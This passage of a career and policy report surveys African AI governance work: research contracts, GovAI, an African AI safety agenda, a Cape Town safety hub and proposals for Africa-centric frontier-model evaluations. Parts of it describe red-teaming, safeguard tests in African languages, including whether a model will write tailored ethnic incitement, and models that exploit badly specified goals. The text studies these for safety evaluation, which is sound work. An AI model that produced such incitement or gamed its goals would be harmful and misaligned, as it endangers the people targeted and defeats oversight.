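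The contract is therefore worth most to people who use the evidence afterwards. A country researcher knows one part of the Index's open data better than anyone else, and could use it to write a policy brief on their own country or a comparison with two neighbours. Without such work, they have little to show a future employer except a line on their CV.

### Comparison with GovAI

GovAI, a research organisation with staff in Britain, the United States and the European Union, offers one of the best-known starting jobs in the field. According to GovAI's *Research Scholar*, the post lasts 12 months and usually pays £75,000 to £95,000 in London or $100,000 to $150,000 in Washington. One scholar in Washington may earn more in a year than all 39 African country researchers combined received for an edition of the Index.

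GovAI can sponsor British visas, but American ones only in exceptional cases. It prefers people to work in London or Washington but considers candidates elsewhere. It pays remote staff about $500 a month for a desk in a shared office. An African researcher could in principle do the job from Nairobi or Accra, but would miss some of the contact with colleagues that makes the year valuable.

Supervision is the biggest difference for a beginner. GovAI scholars choose their own projects, meet a supervisor every week or two, have a second mentor and present unfinished work to colleagues. They get £5,000 for professional development. The topics include how companies manage risk, how AI could cause serious harm, competition between states, economics, public policy and technical governance. GovAI is mainly interested in general-purpose AI systems. It does not list human rights in African countries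 as a topic, but it accepts proposals on other subjects.

Unlike the Cape Town and Wits courses, GovAI doesn't require a degree, but its strongest applicants usually have a graduate degree or relevant experience. Applicants must pass a written application, a reasoning test, at least one paid work test and two interviews. The contract can't be renewed, but scholars may apply for longer posts.

An African researcher can take both routes with little conflict. A country-researcher contract takes a few weeks and doesn't require leaving a job or a country, so it makes sense to do that first and use a paper based on it in an application to GovAI. Nobody has shown that this works, but GovAI asks for evidence of excellent work, and a good paper on a country that few of its staff know well would provide some.

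### Where do people go afterwards?

The Center has trained more than 150 people, not counting those on the free course, and has worked with well over 100 country researchers on each edition of the Index. It does not appear to have published figures on what they did next, and it gives no example of a former student or country researcher who later joined its staff.

Enrolment figures don't show what the training achieved. More than 1,000 people registered for the free course, but most people who sign up for free online courses never finish them, and the Center gives no completion rate. For the university courses, even participants' later work may be weak evidence of an effect. A data protection commissioner who is still working on AI policy a year after the Pretoria course, for example, would almost certainly have been doing so anyway.

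The scholarship holders' comments are warm but mostly describe plans. The Kenyan lawyer intended to use what she had learned to assess AI-driven cyber insurance, and the Sudanese engineer hoped to start AI projects and contribute to national policy. A follow-up a year or two later would show how much of this happened. GovAI provides only slightly more information about outcomes. It names some of the AI companies and think tanks that its former researchers have joined and mentions policy jobs in government, which shows what is possible, but it doesn't say how many of them took such jobs.

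The Center could find out whether its courses and contracts help people's careers more easily than most organisations could, because it has turned so many applicants away. At least 850 people applied unsuccessfully to work on the second edition of the Index, and the Cape Town course had more applicants than it could take. Two years later, the Center could ask both the people it accepted and those who narrowly missed out what they are doing. If both groups had done equally well, the Center would be picking promising people rather than helping them. Until then, applicants could ask the Center to introduce them to two or three former country researchers from their region, and ask those researchers what the contract led to.

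## How does the Center's work relate to frontier AI safety?

The Center approaches AI safety as human rights work. Its publications on the subject are mostly about disinformation, surveillance, online abuse of women and lost jobs, with very little about AI systems that escape human control. The Hub has a broader scope because some of the people attached to it study catastrophic risks.

### The African safety agenda

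*Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams et al., 2025) sets out the Center's position. Seven of its 25 authors worked at the Center, and one worked at IDRC, which funds the Center. Three others, Cecil Abungu, Joanna Wiaterek and Sumaya Nur Adan, have also written about the risks of advanced AI.

The paper defines AI safety broadly, as a field covering the security, ethical, socioeconomic, environmental, technical and existential risks of frontier models. Many of its examples don't involve frontier models, such as police cameras with facial recognition in Uganda or old computers dumped in Ghana. This broad definition gives African governments more reason to care about AI safety but little help in deciding what to do first.

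Segun and colleagues sort the risks into the three categories of the 2025 International AI Safety Report, an expert review written for governments. Malicious use includes the altered audio clips that spread during Kenya's 2022 election and the deepfakes that Ghanaian fraudsters use in mobile money scams. Malfunctions include biased models and diagnostic tools that stop working when the power fails. Systemic risks come from the wide use of AI across society and include the loss of call-centre jobs and the water that data centres consume.

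One section of the paper has "loss of control" in its heading, but the text is about autonomous weapons, drones, private military contractors and terrorist propaganda. It comes closest to the topic when it warns that armed groups might hijack AI-enabled weapons, but a person would still control those systems. The International AI Safety Report treats loss of control as a malfunction in which an AI system operates outside anyone's control. Segun and colleagues apply the phrase to malicious use instead, and leave out the problem that worries many frontier safety researchers most.

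Their main evidence comes from the first edition of the Index. Only 11 of the 41 African countries it covered (26.8%) showed any activity on the safety, accuracy and reliability of AI, by the government or anyone else. Africa had the lowest regional average in this area. Kenya was the only African country with evidence in all three pillars, and some of that evidence was a passage in a government plan saying that a future AI strategy should ensure systems are safe.

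The figure was already old when the paper was published in August 2025, because the evidence only ran to November 2023. It also contains almost no information about frontier risks, since a country could have excellent rules on the accuracy of medical software but no plan for an AI-assisted biological attack.

### Five proposals

Segun and colleagues want African governments to base AI safety policy on human rights, with legal protection for the people most exposed to harm. They also propose an African AI safety institute, public education about AI, an annual African Union forum, and an early warning system for deepfakes and coordinated disinformation. The warning system would come with tests of AI performance in at least 25 African languages.

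The institute is the proposal closest to frontier safety. It would test African-built models, study risks on the continent and try to get enough computing power to evaluate frontier models. Getting that computing power would be hard, since Africa hosts less than 1% of the world's supercomputers. The paper doesn't specify a host or a budget. At the time, Kenya was the only African member of the international network of AI safety institutes, though it had no institute of its own.

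Eswatini's standards authority and a partner called AICE Africa later launched a smaller project, an AI Safety and Standards Centre of Excellence, on 27 October 2026, according to allAfrica's *Eswatini, Aice Africa to Establish Ai Safety Centre* (2026). They plan to train people and help build Africa's capacity to certify AI systems, but the testing laboratory is still a proposal.

The annual forum builds on a commitment in the African Union's Continental AI Strategy, which Adams helped draft. The strategy lists safety standards as the 11th of 15 areas for action. It calls for rules on advanced AI systems, a yearly conference on safety and security, and an expert group on peace and security. The Union has appointed the experts. Segun and colleagues would give the forum a mandate of at least ten years, an annual report on incidents, and the job of negotiating with technology companies for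 the whole continent. Joint negotiation might be the most valuable of these, because few African countries are large enough customers to win concessions alone.

### The Hub

The Hub launched on 28 September 2025 with AI4D funding. Adams leads it with Jonathan Shock, an applied mathematician who was then interim director of the University of Cape Town's AI Initiative. Julius (2025) reported in *UCT leads global conversation on AI safety* that the Hub would spend three years on research, training and policy. Shock said at the launch that existential risks were important but that AI's effects on peace and security in Africa had received far less attention.

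AI4D's *Launch of the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security* (2025) divides the Hub's work into safety, meaning technical ways to make systems reliable, and security, meaning defence against deliberate attacks. But a major project so far is social research. The Global Center on AI Governance describes "learning circles" in which researchers and community organisations discuss how AI harms women and girls. The researchers use these discussions to classify the harms, record them in registers and find gaps in existing policy. A good register could help a regulator who now has only anecdotes, if women trust the project enough to report what happened to them.

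The technical work is mostly at the planning stage. *About the Hub*, from the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security, lists two honours-level courses, an interdisciplinary one on AI safety and a mathematical one on technical safety. In South Africa, honours is usually a one-year degree after the bachelor's. The page also lists quarterly hackathons and workshops on red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The UK government's *UK announces major AI for development initiatives at G20 in South Africa* also mentions tools for detecting risks in several African languages.

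The Hub lists research places for 15 honours students, four master's students and one doctoral student, far more than the Center can offer on its own. The page doesn't list stipends or closing dates. The UCT AI Initiative also advertised a master's fellowship at the Hub for 2026 to 2028, but applications have closed. It focused on mapping AI-related harms and gaps in governance, so it would have suited someone interested in the Center's usual topics better than someone who wanted to study deception in advanced models.

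The Center is also a founding partner of the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI, which launched at India's AI summit in February 2026. Its 15 members include the Indian research group Digital Futures Lab, the African languages project Masakhane and a lab owned by the technology company Cognizant. They plan joint research and assessments led by affected communities. The network may help researchers find collaborators in India or Latin America, but it is too new to have much of a record.

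### Present harms and future ones

The Center criticizes mainstream safety policy for becoming too technical. Segun and colleagues worry that powerful governments will concentrate on how models behave and overlook what AI does to jobs, elections and poor people's rights. The 2026 Index's evidence of government misuse of AI in 35 countries partly supports this concern, since governments can misuse tools such as surveillance cameras without more capable models.

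*Whose Safety?* (2026) makes the same complaint more forcefully, reporting a "complete absence" of attempts to address racism against Black people in the AI safety literature. That finding probably depends on which papers count as safety research, since much work on racial bias is labelled fairness research. *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, published by Tech Policy Press, gives a more concrete example from a UN scientific panel, which described AI systems translating "antibiotics" as "insecticides". Developers' safety tests rarely catch such errors because they seldom include the languages concerned.

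In *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, Iluobe and Selvan (2026) argue that African governments have neglected a different set of problems. They read 35 speeches, press releases and statements from ten countries and the African Union, and national strategies or policy frameworks from 13 countries. They distinguish "proximate" risks, such as disinformation, biased algorithms and cybercrime, from "structural" ones, such as the concentration of power in a few companies or states, the erosion of democracy and AI systems that pursue goals harmful to people.

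All 13 national documents heavily emphasize development. Iluobe and Selvan rated attention to safety as high in only two, Nigeria's and Morocco's, and low in six. Where governments did discuss safety, they nearly always meant proximate risks.

Each document gets a single score for safety, so a reader can't tell from the scores how much of Nigeria's "high" concerned structural risks. Some of the sorting is also debatable. Iluobe and Selvan cite the discussion of data colonialism and platform power in Kenya's strategy as part of its work on proximate risks, but by their own definition both topics look structural.

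Abungu and four co-authors made a related case in 2024 in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*. Segun and colleagues cite that paper when they write that African communities may suffer more from AI because they are already vulnerable and short of resources. In *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa*, Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo (2025) also expect advanced AI to do disproportionately severe damage in Africa, and want the region to train its own experts.

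The Center's best reply is that an African government can stop its own police from misusing facial recognition but has almost no influence over how an American company trains its next model. Iluobe and Selvan partly agree, writing that domestic regulation can deal with many proximate risks while structural ones need international coordination. A ministry with three people working on AI might reasonably start with the problems it can solve.

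Iluobe and Selvan answer that waiting would be harmful, because countries are now choosing infrastructure, standards and suppliers that will be hard to change later, and a few governments are writing the international rules without much African involvement. They also reject the idea that safety is a luxury for rich countries, because disinformation, surveillance and job losses have already reached Africa. That is a good argument for safety in general, but it supports the Center's agenda at least as much as theirs.

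Despite their different labels, both sides think African governments do too little about safety, want those governments to have more say in international decisions, and worry about dependence on foreign technology companies. Adams's argument about AI and empire is largely about concentrated power, which Iluobe and Selvan count as a structural risk.

The remaining dispute is mainly about misaligned AI and who should get scarce money and staff. Iluobe and Selvan have found a real gap on misalignment, and the Center's own safety paper has the same gap. Neither side has compared how much harm a given sum would prevent, so it is hard to say who is right about the money.

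### Testing frontier models for African conditions

*Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations* (Ireri, Abungu and colleagues, 2026) is the best attempt to combine the two agendas. It examines how the severe harms that frontier safety researchers study might happen in places with weak infrastructure. Developers mostly design their safety tests for rich countries, so a model that passes may still be dangerous elsewhere. In sub-Saharan Africa, for example, only 40% of health facilities have reliable electricity, yet the Gates Foundation and OpenAI plan to bring AI tools to 1,000 clinics in Rwanda and other African countries.

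Ireri and colleagues count a risk as severe if it could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost a country 5% of its annual GDP. Anthropic and OpenAI use similar casualty numbers but set the economic threshold at hundreds of billions of dollars. A loss of $200 billion would be about 6% of Britain's annual output but more than 150% of Kenya's. Under the 5% rule, the threshold would be about $6.5 billion for Kenya and around $41 million for São Tomé and Príncipe, Africa's smallest economy.

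The rule makes sense as a measure of how badly a country would suffer, but developers may not be able to use it, because they would have to look for fairly small losses in dozens of countries whose economies they barely know.

Their threat model has three parts. A hazard is the source of danger, a vulnerability is a weakness that lets the hazard do damage, and exposure is the point where the two meet. A researcher starts with a past disaster, works out how the three combined, and asks where frontier AI could have made the disaster much worse. If there is a plausible answer, the researcher builds a detailed scenario and tests models against it.

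In the case of ethnic violence, the hazard might be an armed group that uses a model to write incitement in local languages, and the vulnerability might be a weak state with few fact-checkers. People could be exposed even if they are offline, because radio and text messages can carry the material. An evaluator could test whether a model will write incitement tailored to a particular ethnic conflict, and whether its safeguards work as well in the local language as in English.

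Ireri and colleagues propose different methods for different conditions. Where money is short, they recommend desk research on similar past events and simple scenarios. Where few people know both AI and the local setting, they suggest asking AI specialists what models can do and local health or conflict experts what would happen next. For weak states, they prefer a method from safety engineering that traces how control over a system can fail. For instance, if the internet connection drops while a person is supervising an AI agent, the agent needs to stop safely by itself.

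They also conclude that misalignment wouldn't work differently in Africa. Developers everywhere train models with the same mathematics and similar architectures, so a model that exploits a badly specified goal will do so "in Lagos or London". Because African languages and conditions are rare in the training data, they may expose faults the model already had. A researcher who wants to understand misalignment itself therefore has little reason to look for a specifically African version.

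Ireri and colleagues did not test any models, so it is still unknown whether a current system would fail in the ways they describe. They admit that their method, which starts from past disasters, handles entirely new dangers badly. They also count only harms that are sudden and would not have happened without frontier AI. It would be very hard to prove that a massacre in a region with a long history of violence would not have happened without frontier AI. Requiring harms to be sudden also excludes most of what the Center studies, since job losses, biased lending and routine surveillance do their damage slowly.

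Other researchers have begun to build the missing tests. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) cites UbuntuGuard, a benchmark based on questions from 155 African experts, which found that English-centred tests overstate how safe models are in other languages. *AfriGuard* (2026) presents ten categories of unsafe content for African languages, drawn partly from AI companies' policies and partly from Segun and colleagues' framework. So the Center's broad agenda has already helped people who build technical safeguards. Both projects make it more plausible that dangerous failures go unnoticed, though neither shows that a language gap could kill thousands of people.

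Cost may be less of an obstacle than Ireri and colleagues suggest. They estimate that a project using 50 million tokens (the chunks of text that models process) could cost $6,000 a month, at $10 per million tokens of output. At that price, 50 million tokens cost $500, so the $6,000 figure may be a yearly total or a mistake. Testing several models would cost more, and running the largest open models on one's own hardware could cost $40,000 to $300,000. But a modest grant can cover a small study that uses a company's paid service.

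### Options for a researcher focused on frontier risks

The Center has little to offer someone who mainly wants to prevent AI catastrophes. Its staff know African policy well and can introduce people to the officials who write it, but its safety agenda includes very little on misalignment. The Hub is more promising, especially if the technical honours course and the doctoral place go ahead. The evaluations paper has nine authors, including Shock and four others who list both the Hub and the ILINA Program as affiliations. British and Canadian aid supported Shock's work on the paper, so the Hub's funders have already paid for some work on severe risks.

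The ILINA Program is the closest match among the African groups. Five of the paper's authors belong to it, including Ireri and Abungu. Mark Gitau's path gives some idea of how a beginner might get in. In March 2025 he submitted a law thesis at Strathmore University, *Legally Mandated Pre-Deployment Evaluations* (Gitau, 2025), on testing medical AI before hospitals use it. Abungu supervised the thesis, and less than a year later Gitau co-wrote the paper. One case doesn't show how often ILINA takes people on, so anyone interested could write to its researchers, ideally with a draft on a related topic.

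When Civic Tech Field Guide's *The AI Governance Fellowship* (2024) listed the Equiano Institute's fellowship as active in October 2024, the programme focused on fairness and integrity in AI across the Global South, which is closer to the Center's interests. Applicants should check whether it still runs. Wiaterek, whom the 2025 safety agenda lists under Equiano, also co-founded the Centre for AI Security and Access, where Adan works too.

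Cape Town also has a fellowship in cooperative AI, the study of how AI systems can work with each other and with people. Manifund's *Fund a Fellow for the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship*, an appeal to donors, puts the cost at about $20,500 per fellow, including a stipend of roughly $9,400 (46%). The fellowship had money for six fellows and room for up to nine more. The organisers plan to work with ILINA, the university and the Center, and to connect fellows with mentors abroad. The fellowship may be the best option for someone who wants technical supervision but can't easily get a visa.

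All of these groups are small. *The AI safety conversation is missing 1.4 billion people*, a forum post by someone who works on the subject, estimates that the people doing AI safety work in Africa "can be counted on two hands". That is probably too low, since the evaluations paper alone has nine authors, though not all of them are based in Africa. A newcomer can get to know much of the field quickly, but may struggle to find a supervisor with time. A good way to approach any of these groups would be with a small test of one model in one African language, based on the scenarios that Ireri and colleagues describe.
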